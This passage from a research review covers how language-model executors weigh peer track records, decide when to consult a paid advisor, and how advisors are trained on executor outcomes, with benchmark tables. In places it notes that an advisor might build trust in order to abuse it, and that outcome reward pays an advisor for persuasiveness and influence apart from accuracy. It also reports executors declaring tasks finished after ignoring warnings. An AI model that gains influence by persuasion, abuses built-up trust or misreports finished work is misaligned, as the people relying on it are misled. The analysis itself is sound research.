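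A further test used four peers and newer models, with questions from GPQA and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. In the scripted setting, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. These are the MMLU-Pro results when the executor saw only the peers' answers. The two-stage column includes the naming step.

| Executor | Alone | With peers, no history | Two stages |
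|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 67.8% | 73.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.8% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, untrained | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% |

The two-stage prompt was enough for Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning added nothing to that model's score but raised Qwen3-8B's by 13 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored nearly perfectly with no extra training.

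In this comparison, the executors in the middle column get no history, so the gains combine the value of having a record with the value of reading it separately. Only the smaller two-peer experiment distinguishes the two. Some of the gains on GPQA also reflect a weak baseline. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 67.5% with two stages and 47.5% without history, but the untrained model scored 65.0% without history. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so the difference between 65.0% and 67.5% is one question.

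### When the trusted peer is wrong

Zhou and colleagues repeated the Flip test with the two-stage method. On GPQA, with only the peers' answers visible, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. The drop confirms that the method works as intended, because the model now relies on the record. But this reliance also makes the model more vulnerable when a good record stops predicting good answers, either because an advisor was updated or because it built up trust in order to abuse it. Gemini scored 87.5% without any history, so it would do better to ignore the record if peers swapped roles, as in the Flip test, on more than 16% of questions.

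The method does not fix the All Wrong case, in which all four peers are wrong, and often makes it worse. The researchers tested three models on GPQA, none of them trained with reinforcement learning for this task. They also tried adding the model's own separate solution to the answer stage. The first three columns below show accuracy in the All Wrong case when the model saw only the peers' answers.

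| Executor | No history | Two stages | Two stages plus own solution | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |

The method scored below the no-history baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons, counting the versions with visible reasoning and those without the naming step. The executor can use a track record to identify the best peer, but it needs other evidence, such as its own solution, to detect when that peer is wrong. Adding the executor's solution raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though every model still did worse than it would have done alone. The researchers recommend including such cases in training but did not test this.

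### Why outcome reward looked better in KAIROS

On KAIROS, the quiz benchmark by Song and colleagues, GRPO training with an outcome reward raised accuracy by about 8 points when peers were present. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, the published version of that paper, concludes that careful GRPO training makes smaller models more accurate and more robust. The KAIROS and *Epistemic Context Learning* papers share several authors and used similar training, so the difference in their results probably comes from how the peers were built.

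KAIROS assigns each peer's behavior at random, so with three to six peers, no peer gives the right answer on roughly 18% of questions. Song and colleagues built the training questions the same way, so a model that only chose among its peers' answers would have earned no reward on those questions. In the two-peer experiment, every training question came with a right answer from at least one peer, so the model could stop solving problems itself and still earn reward.

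The track record also matters less in KAIROS, because a peer's earlier answers don't predict whether its current answer is right. A model loses nothing by ignoring them, so the benchmark can't show whether a model has failed to learn whom to trust. The favorable result therefore shows that outcome reward can preserve a model's own problem-solving when peers are often wrong, but not that it teaches a model to use a track record.

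In KAIROS, models responded to how often peers had agreed with them rather than how often those peers had been right. When peers proposed a tempting wrong answer, the untrained Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. The model can easily see past agreement because the prompt includes its own earlier answers, but it has to work out whether the peers were right.

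### A memory outside the model

A developer can also keep the record in a separate store and update it after each task. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) builds such a store for a central model that chooses among several peers. The store adapts the count with forgetting for advisors whose reliability varies by subject.

The central model first converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what kind of task it is. Once the right answer is known, the store records +1 for each peer that was right and −1 for each that was wrong, along with the question's vector. Apart from a constant, a peer's score on a new question is

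score = sum over past questions of (outcome × forgetting factor^age × similarity²)

where age is the number of updates since, and similarity measures how closely the two questions' vectors point in the same direction. A past question with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81 before forgetting, and one with a similarity of 0.3 has a weight of only 0.09. A second table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, so that agreement between similar peers need not count as independent support.

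The peers' accuracy on the training questions varied widely by subject. Gemma-3-4B answered 81% of mathematics questions correctly but only 12.8% of questions about reading passages, where Phi-4-mini scored 83.7%. Always using Phi-4-mini, the best peer overall, would have given 52% accuracy across mathematics, reading and programming. Using the best peer for each subject would have given 64%.

To test how the memory handles change, Feng and colleagues took questions that the peer that was usually best had answered correctly and another peer had got wrong, then swapped the two peers' answers on a share of them. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3.5-9B as the central model. The Beta count keeps a single score per peer across all subjects, with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

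| Method | None swapped | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model judges the answers | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Beta count | 51.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| Σ-Mem scores alone | 77.4% | 56.2% | 67.1% | 74.8% |
| Σ-Mem combined with the model's judgment | 71.8% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| Best single peer in hindsight | 55.7% | 62.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |

The memory helped when one pattern of reliability dominated and hurt when half the answers were swapped. Feng and colleagues describe this failure as faithful behavior, because the record was ambiguous. That explains the poor scores, but a better system would detect the ambiguity and rely more on the central model, which scored 68.9% on its own.

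They say the Beta count did poorly on the unswapped questions because it used one score for all subjects. Its short memory must also have lowered its accuracy, because always using the best single peer would have scored higher in every column. A separate Beta count for each subject would have been a fairer baseline. On six further benchmarks, choosing a peer by memory alone scored about 60.7%, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 60.8% for choosing the best peer on each subtest in hindsight.

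### Grading the record

Σ-Mem uses benchmark results that show whether each peer was right, and its accuracy fell as the researchers revealed fewer of these results. In real use, an executor may get such feedback from a test or a later failure, but often it gets none. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, the model judged the peers' past answers itself. The trained Qwen3-4B identified the reliable peer 96.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 52.5% on GPQA, where chance is 25%. An executor therefore judges its advisor least accurately on hard subjects, where it most needs advice.

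Grading an advisor by how often it agrees with the executor is especially risky. Suppose an executor is right 60% of the time on four-option questions. One advisor is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, while another is an exact copy of the executor. The executor would agree with the better advisor on only 51% of questions and with its copy on all of them, so it would fully trust the copy, which could never correct its mistakes.

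The executor's choices can also limit its evidence about the advisor. An advisor that starts with three wrong suggestions has an estimated reliability of 0.2. If the executor ignores the advisor after that and sees outcomes only for advice it follows, the estimate will stay at 0.2 even if the advisor improves. The executor would need to try the advice occasionally to correct the estimate, but some of the models that Chu and Huang tested prioritized immediate savings over learning about a partner.

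Peers that are always right or always wrong make learning an advisor's reliability look easier than it is, because one correctly graded round is enough to tell them apart. Qwen3-4B scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro with two rounds of history and 90.0% with five. If one advisor were right 80% of the time and another 60%, comparing their scores over five rounds would identify the better one only about 75% of the time. Reaching 96% would take about 30 rounds, even with perfect grading.

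Zhou and colleagues also tested a more natural setting, in which the peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, with only the peers' answers visible, the two-stage method with naming raised the average accuracy of the six larger executors by about 2 points over no history. The gain was 6 points when the peers were scripted. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro benefited little, and the researchers suggest this is because the strongest peer had the same knowledge they did.

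## Learning when to ask for advice

An executor that has an accurate estimate of its advisor's reliability must still decide when to ask for advice. Each consultation takes money and time, and many systems also cap the number of calls. As with checking a suggestion, asking is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the resources it uses.

Suppose an executor succeeds on 90% of easy tasks alone and 92% with advice, and on 30% of hard tasks alone and 60% with advice. If a solved task earns 1 point, advice adds an average of 0.02 points on an easy task and 0.30 on a hard one. If each request for advice carries a penalty between those values, the executor should ask only on hard tasks. It should always ask if the penalty is below 0.02 and never ask if it is above 0.30.

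### Telling the executor the price

The simplest approach is to tell the executor the penalty for asking and let it decide. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or from an expert, but a model that asked the expert lost a fixed number of points plus a penalty for waiting. When the waiting penalty was 1.5 points, a model that asked ended with −0.5 points at best, while one that answered alone could not score below 0. The models still asked in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

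When the penalty for waiting rose from 0 to 0.1, four of the seven models asked for help 12 to 14 percentage points more often, although the penalty was meant to discourage asking. The expert's stated accuracy had little effect on how often the models asked. When asking carried no penalty and the stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, their rates of asking changed by between −4 and +6 points, while a model maximizing its expected score would have asked 42 to 72 points more often.

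The models seem to have difficulty combining the numbers. On a purely numerical version of the task, they almost always identified the larger of two numbers, but when given accuracies and costs, they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. When given the two expected scores, they chose it in 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. Adding such scores to real questions was less useful because it made the three models that You and colleagues tested this way worse at answering on their own.

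In another test, You and colleagues kept the answers of eight models and an expert model fixed, and used a formula to choose between each model's answer and the expert's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models decide for themselves. A version that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question did at least as well, so the gain came from taking the price into account rather than from recognizing hard questions.

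### ARIA

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, also take the decision away from the executor. Their system, ARIA, adds a small controller to an agent framework in which an orchestrating model gives the executor its instructions. The controller can call the advisor at three kinds of contact point:

- before the executor's next instruction
- when progress has stalled and the orchestrator is about to make a new plan
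- just before the executor delivers its final result

At each decision point, the controller decides whether to consult the advisor. If it does, the advisor reads the whole transcript and writes an assessment with recommended next steps, which the executor can follow, adapt or ignore.

The controller bases its choice on three facts about the run:

| Fact | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Position in the run | First contact point; second or third; later; just before delivery |
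| Latest output | None yet; no error; an error |
| Earlier advice in this run | Yes; no |

These combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. None uses the executor's estimate of its own performance, because language models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

The controller learns from the return of each finished run:

return = success (1 or 0) − charge × number of consultations

charge = λ × (average cost of one consultation ÷ average cost per task of consulting at every contact point)

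Here λ sets the penalty for consulting the advisor. At the default of 0.10, consulting at every contact point carries a penalty of about a tenth of the value of a solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, one consultation cost about $0.049 and consulting at every contact point cost $0.166 per task, so the penalty for one consultation is 0.029. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least about 3 percentage points.

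Suppose the controller stays silent at the first contact point, consults at the second, consults again before delivery, and the task succeeds. The method scores each choice by taking the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and subtracting 0.029 for each consultation from that point onward. The first two choices score 1 − 2 × 0.029 = 0.94, and the last scores 0.97. If the task had failed, the scores would have been −0.06, −0.06 and −0.03. The method keeps a running average of the scores for each choice in each state. After training, the controller makes whichever choice has the higher average, and stays silent if they are equal.

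The controller trained on about 150 runs for SWE-bench, while both language models stayed unchanged. It chose at random 40% of the time at first and 10% later, to keep collecting evidence about both choices.

### Results and timing

The executor, Gemini 3 Flash, could consult the advisor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at most four times per task. Sowietzki and colleagues also tested the models on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, and the telecom part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the cost of one run through each test set of 40 or 50 tasks, averaged over three runs.

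| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Asking at random times | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
| Always asking | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Fixed schedule | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
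| Advisor alone | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

The fixed schedule calls the advisor near the start and end of a task and when progress stalls, as Anthropic suggests for its advisor tool. The costs don't include the runs that trained the controller.

On SWE-bench, ARIA scored 20 points higher than random timing with a similar number of consultations (2.78 per task against 2.53), so the timing mattered. On Terminal-Bench, where tasks have less in common, ARIA only matched the fixed schedule. ARIA's results varied by 3 to 5 points from run to run, so the small differences on Terminal-Bench mean little.

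The four-call cap explains some of ARIA's lead over always asking. An average SWE-bench task had between five and six contact points, so a controller that always asked would often have used up its calls before the pre-delivery contact point, where ARIA made 53.5% of its SWE-bench calls. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra round of revision the executor gets if the advisor finds a problem before delivery.

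Letting the orchestrating model decide when to call the advisor worked less well. It called the advisor only 0.41 times per SWE-bench task, mostly in the last third of the run, and the system solved 29.3% of the tasks.

### Advice that the executor ignored

Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model identify the main cause of each failure. On SWE-bench, the two most important causes were that the executor did not properly check its result and that it ignored advice.

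| Method | Failed verification | Ignored advice |
|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 86% | not applicable |
| Orchestrating model decides | 83% | 0% |
| Asking at random times | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed schedule | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 34% | 58% |

Over three runs of 50 tasks, ignored advice accounts for about 45 failures with ARIA and about 17 with random timing, so it increased in number as well as in share, even though total failures fell. The executor ignored advice most often just before delivery, which is also when ARIA asks for it most. On τ²-bench, the executor rarely ignored advice at any stage.

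The model's label matched human judgment in 35 of the 40 failed runs that were checked, including 7 of the 10 from ARIA. In every checked run where the last consultation warned of a problem, the executor received the warning but made no correction and declared the task finished. The same model gave the advice and assigned the labels, which could make it more likely to blame the executor.

These failures look like under-deference, but the labels don't show whether the advice would have worked. If following it had led to a solution in all 45 runs, ARIA would have solved 78% of the tasks, well above the 62% that the advisor solved alone, so some of the advice was probably not enough to solve the task. Still, better timing can't help when the executor doesn't act on the advice.

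### How the price shapes behavior

Sowietzki and colleagues also calculated SWE-bench policies for two higher prices.

| λ | Charge per consultation | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| 0.35 | 0.103 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.147 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 |

The policies calculated for higher prices skipped consultations that were worth having. At λ = 0.35, the original policy would have earned a return of 0.48 − 2.78 × 0.103 = 0.19 per task, while the policy calculated for that price earned 0.13. At λ = 0.50, never asking would have earned 0.18, more than any of the three policies. This is probably because the researchers reused the training runs from the original price instead of training again. The training set also excluded tasks that neither model could solve alone, so the learned values would not fit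 the test tasks exactly.

They did not try a lower price, but the results of always asking suggest what effect one would have. With the cap raised to ten calls, always asking solved 54.7% of SWE-bench tasks for $27.81. That is about three more tasks out of 50 than ARIA solved, at roughly $1.70 for each extra task. A developer who values a solved task at more than that would be better off with the extra calls. On τ²-bench, the higher cap added $5.04 to the cost and lowered the success rate.

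When training changes the executor, too small a penalty for asking also encourages it to depend on the advisor. Kim, Li and Lee (2026) warn in *Learning to Ask* that rewarding only the final answer can make a model ask too often. An executor that always has help gets little practice working alone, which was also the weakness of the model that trained with a hint on every problem.

If the penalty for asking is too high, the mistake can be hard to correct later. Once an executor has stopped asking for advice, training has no requests to reinforce, just as it has no refusals to reinforce when an executor always accepts advice. Lowering the penalty doesn't change this. ARIA's random choices during training guard against the problem.

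A charge on every call can also discourage asking on the hardest tasks. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, the attempts with the fewest calls have the highest reward, and training makes asking less likely. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, avoid this by charging only for successful attempts:

reward = 1 − λ × relative cost, if the answer is right; 0, if it is wrong

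Then, when a whole group of attempts fails, the model learns nothing about when to ask for advice. The drawback is that it does not learn to save money on tasks it will fail anyway.

### Being unsure and being likely to benefit

An unsure executor gains nothing from asking if the advisor doesn't know the answer either, or if every plausible answer leads to the same action. Advice may be especially useful when the executor is confident but wrong. In ARIA's training runs on SWE-bench, the estimated benefit of asking was largest just before delivery, when the latest output contained no error and the executor had received no advice. Asking then raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, although the true figure could be anywhere from 15 to 85.

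Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, built a gate that estimates the benefit before each call:

1. It predicts how likely the advisor is to give each possible answer.
2. For each answer, it works out what the agent would do next. If the agent would reject the advice and keep its own action, that answer adds no value.
3. It averages the value of these actions and subtracts the value of acting without advice.
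4. It subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the remainder is at least the price.

For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the advisor will name an action worth 0.10 more than the agent's own choice, and that otherwise the agent would keep its choice. The advice is then worth 0.03 on average. With a margin of 0.01, the gate triggers a request for advice if the penalty for asking is at most 0.02.

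In the main tests, a small reinforcement-learning agent moved through a grid to find objects while a language model suggested actions. The table gives the average reward per episode and the total number of calls over 60 episodes, with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the advisor.

| When the agent asks | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093, no calls | 0.124, no calls |
| At every step | 0.056, 3,408 calls | 0.054, 3,413 calls |
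| When uncertain | 0.087, 557 calls | 0.111, 585 calls |
| When the gate predicts enough value | 0.122, 75 calls | 0.116, 59 calls |

On both tasks, asking at every step was worse than never asking, because the advisor's poor suggestions kept replacing the actions of an agent that was improving through practice. Asking when uncertain was also no better than never asking. The gate helped on the first task but not on the second, where it still made 59 calls.

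Shihab and colleagues compared the gate with a simple schedule that made the same number of calls, all of them early. The schedule did about as well as the gate in every comparison, so the gate's success may not be due to when it called the advisor. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking a weak advisor rarely than for predicting the value of each call.

The gate asked for advice much less often when the penalty for each call was higher. On the first task, it made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05. The margin for error acts as an additional penalty. The margin with a mathematical guarantee was 2.14, so large that the gate never asked.

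Lee and colleagues studied the same distinction in small language models. They interrupted failed attempts at science and mathematics problems and inserted either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?", or relevant information. When the model had never reached the right answer by continuing alone, the information helped much more than the prompt. The small models already expressed doubt often, so a rule that called the advisor at each sign of doubt would have made many calls that more thinking could replace.

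They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to ask stronger models for missing information. At the points where it chose to ask, the reply raised its chance of success by an average of 5.3 percentage points, while further thinking added almost nothing. When given eight attempts at each hard problem, the trained model solved 46.0% of them at least once, compared with 24.4% for the original model, which had access to the same help but no training in using it.

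### COREA

*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, a system that uses only a small model's confidence to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. The small model answers each question and states its confidence. If that is below a threshold, the larger model answers the whole question instead, so the small model never has to judge any advice.

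Training uses GRPO with rewards for right answers and correct formatting, plus a confidence reward:

confidence reward = −|share of the group's answers that are right − stated confidence|

If six of eight attempts at a question are right, each attempt gets the highest reward by stating a confidence of 0.75. The Brier reward described earlier instead compares each attempt's confidence with its own result.

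Before training, the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated a confidence near 1 for almost every answer. Rewarding only right answers made it more accurate, but it then passed only 1% of 500 mathematics problems to the larger model. With the confidence reward, it passed on 60%, and the pair scored 67.5%, compared with 69.0% for the larger model alone. The cost fell by only 6.7%, because the system pays for both models on every question the small model passes on. On other mathematics sets, the small model passed on 36% of questions, and the cost fell by 21.5% for a loss of 1.7 points.

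The threshold was 0.69, the larger model's average accuracy on the 500 problems. This is the earlier rule of switching when the advisor's reliability exceeds the executor's confidence, with the price set to zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 saved another 14% of the cost and lost only 0.6 points. The larger model added little on questions where the small model's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.69, presumably because it often got them wrong too. The small model's confidence can't be used to predict this, since it measures only the small model's chance of being right.

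Directly estimating the benefit of help requires comparing outcomes with and without it. *Ask on Demand* (2026) makes this comparison for models that work as a team. It trains a gate to allow a request for help if the help raised the team's reward, or left the reward unchanged and lowered the remaining cost.

### Training the executor to ask and to act

None of these gates changes how an executor uses the advice it gets. SWE-Protégé, a method by Kon and colleagues (2026), trains a small software-engineering model both to recognize when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance. According to Kim and colleagues, the method heavily penalizes any run in which the model never calls the expert. The penalty in effect rewards the first call, so the model is sure to practise using advice, but it also learns to ask on tasks it could have solved alone.

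Kim and colleagues reward asking only on problems that the executor often fails. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in three stages, with at most one call per problem:

1. The executor tries each problem 16 times without help. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, later attempts earn a reward for asking. Otherwise they earn one for not asking.
2. A second small model learns to write the question for the advisor, which sees nothing else. It earns a reward only if the question is complete, the reply fits a length limit and the executor then gives the right answer.
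3. The executor practises the whole process. Its tokens up to the call are rewarded mainly for the right decision about asking, and its tokens after the call only for a right final answer.

The split in the third stage can reward a good decision to ask even if the executor then misuses the advice, which plain outcome reward cannot do.

Before training, the executor asked for advice less often on harder mathematics problems. After training, it asked on about 20% of problems in an easier set and 85% in a set from a difficult competition. On one competition set, it beat an ideal router that always sent each problem to whichever of the two models did better on it. A router has to give the whole problem to one model, while the executor can get help with the step where it is stuck. The first-stage reward still depends on whether the executor needs help rather than whether the advice would help,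 because a problem that neither model can solve counts as one to ask about.

Skill in asking may carry over between kinds of work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded models for asking a human good questions. Training on database queries improved their questions on software tasks, and vice versa. ARIA's policies are more specific to their tasks. On SWE-bench, over half the calls came just before delivery, while on τ²-bench 82.2% came in the later part of the run but before that point.

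## Training the advisor on the executor's results

A developer can also leave the executor unchanged and train the advisor. This may be the only option when the executor is one of the strongest models, because companies usually sell access to those models without letting customers change the weights. The advisor writes advice, and its reward depends on what the executor does after reading it. The advisor therefore gets no extra reward for good advice that the executor ignores, and it can get full reward for bad advice if the executor succeeds anyway.

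### Advisor Models

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, introduced a method called Advisor Models, the Berkeley project mentioned earlier. Each training step has four parts:

1. The advisor reads a task and writes several pieces of advice, for example eight.
2. The executor attempts the task once with each piece.
3. A program or a judging model scores each result.
4. GRPO compares the scores and makes the advisor more likely to write the advice that led to the better results.

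The advisors were small Qwen models, weaker than most of the executors they advised. Anthropic's tool doesn't allow such pairings, but a weaker advisor can still help if it learns something the executor doesn't know. In one test, five users each wanted reviews of a particular length, which the prompt did not state. For a user who wanted 10 words, the advisor recommended 500 to 600 before training and 8 to 10 after. Training brought no significant gain on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The researchers attribute this to the advisor having nothing new to teach.

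In the two-step version, the advisor sees only the task, and the executor then answers with the advice in its prompt. In the three-step version, the executor makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the executor revises. Finding faults in an answer is easier than giving advice without seeing one, and an executor that was right the first time can keep its answer. The extra attempt doubles the number of executor calls when the system is in use. For training, developers can generate the first attempts once and reuse them.

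On longer tasks, the advisor commented after every five actions. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the executor choose when to ask, but it rarely asked without training.

### Tax returns and stronger executors

The three-step version worked better on a tax benchmark, where the executor reads a person's details and the filing instructions, then calculates the tax owed or refunded. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone. An untrained advisor lowered this to 52.0%, and training the advisor raised it to 76.8%. The test had only 25 tax returns, so the 12-point gain over no advisor amounts to three returns.

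One training run needs 32,000 executor calls, because the advisor writes eight pieces of advice per task on each of 20 passes through 200 tasks. That would have cost too much with an expensive executor, so Asawa and colleagues trained the advisors with cheap executors and then used the same advisors with stronger ones.

| Task and executor | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (used in training) | 64.8% | 76.8% |
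| Tax, GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation, GPT-4o mini (used in training) | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| Translation, GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Translation, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Software, Gemini 2.5 Flash (used in training) | 19.1 steps | 14.4 steps |
| Software, Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 steps | 26.3 steps |

In the translation task, models translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and are scored on how similar their output is to a reference translation. GPT-5 gained little there, probably because it already knew most of what the advisor had learned. On the software tasks, the goal was to fix at least as many problems in fewer steps, and the trained advisor achieved this with both Gemini models. The paper's abstract lists a 24.6% reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro's reduction was 17%.

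When developers can change the executor's weights, training the executor directly may work better than training an advisor. On the translation task, a small Qwen executor's score rose from 31.2 to 39.0 with a trained advisor, and to 42.4 when the researchers trained the executor itself.

### The credit problem

Let *f* be the probability that the executor follows the advice, *q* the probability that the advice is right, and *s* the probability that the executor succeeds when it doesn't follow the advice. The advisor's expected reward is

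fq + (1 − f)s

If *q* rises by a small amount, the reward rises by *f* times that amount. If *f* rises, the reward rises by (*q* − *s*) times the increase. The table shows these effects for *q* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6.

| Share of advice followed | Expected reward | Gain if advice is right 10 points more often | Gain if the executor follows it 10 points more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
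| 50% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An advisor that the executor mostly ignores therefore learns little about giving better advice. On average, right advice earns exactly *f* more reward than wrong advice, where *f* is the fraction of the time the executor follows the advice. When *f* is small, random variation between attempts easily hides this difference. With these numbers, training needs about 30 times as many executor runs to detect the difference when the executor follows the advice 10% of the time as when it follows it half the time. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, but this amplifies the random variation as much as the difference.

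Outcome reward also encourages an advisor to be persuasive whenever its advice is better than the executor's own work. When the advisor has little influence, becoming more persuasive can raise its reward more than becoming more accurate, as in the first row. When the advice is worse than the executor's own work, q − s is negative and having less influence raises the reward.

The formula assumes that the executor follows right and wrong advice equally often. If it follows right advice with probability f₁ and wrong advice with probability f₂, the expected reward becomes

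q × [f₁ + (1 − f₁)s] + (1 − q) × (1 − f₂)s

Raising f₁ now increases the advisor's reward by q(1 − s), or 0.32 per unit, and raising f₂ reduces it by (1 − q)s, or 0.12 per unit. An advisor that can tell which of its suggestions are doubtful gets the most reward by pressing the good ones and hedging the rest. If it can't tell, the net effect is 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20, which is q − s again, and it gets the most reward by pressing every suggestion. It is then also rewarded for gaining influence in ways that don't improve its advice.

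The tax results don't show how much of the improvement came from better advice. To produce a score of 76.8%, the advice must have been right 89% of the time if GPT-4.1 mini followed it half the time, but only 77% of the time if GPT-4.1 mini always followed it. Examples from the software task suggest that training can affect both how accurate the advice is and how much it influences the executor. For one problem, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with a guess at the fix, while the trained advisor gave a single command for finding the relevant code, which is easier to follow and contains less that could be wrong.

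### Comparing advice from the same starting point

In a long task, the advisor may comment several times, and the final result doesn't show which comment mattered. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) reduces this problem with a method called Caddie. The executor works up to a random step, the advisor writes 16 pieces of advice, and the executor continues the task once with each piece. All 16 continuations share the same history, so the differences in their results come from the advice and from chance. Caddie trains the advisor by reinforcement learning with DAPO, a GRPO variant that skips groups of continuations whose rewards are all equal.

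The advisor, Qwen3-4B, trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. Another copy of Qwen3-4B served as the executor during training. In the test, the executor chose when to ask the advisor for help. The table shows the share of 200 questions answered correctly, averaged over eight attempts at each question.

| Executor | No advisor | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
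|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |

Kimi K3 did worse with a second copy of itself as an untrained advisor (30.2%) than with no advisor, so general ability did not make up for the lack of training. The gains were smaller when the executors had to search Wikipedia instead of a supplied set of passages, ranging from 0.8 to 6.2 points for the three executors not used in training.

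Advice also has to suit the executor's current weaknesses. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B directly on the questions, it reached 49.7% without an advisor. The existing advisor then added only 2 points, while a new advisor trained with the improved executor added 14.

Polezhaev and colleagues also examined whether executors used the advice in web research and customer service tasks. They classed the advice as followed, partly followed or ignored, and report that executors followed most of it exactly or in part. This puts *f* well above zero, which helps explain why outcome reward could work. The count probably overstates the advisor's influence, because executors might have taken some of the suggested steps anyway. The executors had also asked for the advice, which may have made them more likely to use it.

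### The result with advice minus the result without

To find out what the advice contributed, a developer can also run the executor without it and use the difference as the reward:

reward = result with advice − result without advice

On average this equals fq + (1 − f)s − s, or f(q − s). An advisor that is ignored gets zero reward, even on easy tasks, and one whose advice does harm gets a negative reward.

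Subtracting the executor's unaided result does not remove the advisor's incentive to persuade. On any given task, *s* is the same whatever the advisor writes, so more accurate advice still raises the reward in proportion to *f*, and more influence raises it in proportion to *q* − *s*. Polezhaev and colleagues show that the subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged, apart from the effect of limits on the size of each update. GRPO's group average already corrects similarly for easy and hard tasks.

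Individual updates can still differ. Suppose the executor succeeds 90% of the time alone but averages 50% across eight pieces of advice. GRPO reinforces a piece that leads to 60% success because it beats that average, while subtracting the unaided success rate gives the same piece a score of −0.3. In a trial by Polezhaev and colleagues, the subtraction seemed to help early in training and hurt later, but they tracked only 20 questions and could not establish which method was better.

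The main drawback is the extra executor runs. Testing 16 pieces of advice once each takes 16 runs, and pairing each with its own unaided run takes 32. Sharing a single unaided run among all the pieces takes only 17, but one success or failure is a poor estimate of *s*, the executor's unaided success rate. If *s* is 0.6, that estimate has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 0.12 for the average of 16 runs. The developer must also restore the same state for every run, including any files and running programs. When advice always comes at the start of a task, the developer could avoid most of this extra work by measuring *s* once for a fixed executor and storing it.

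Averaging over repeated runs with advice also reduces noise, but Asawa and colleagues found that it required too many executor calls, since N runs take N times as many calls as one. In the Caddie experiments, five runs per piece of advice gave similar final results to one run.

Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, use the comparison only to penalize harm. Leaving out bonuses for format and quality, their reward is

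reward = result with advice − κ × (any drop below the result without advice)

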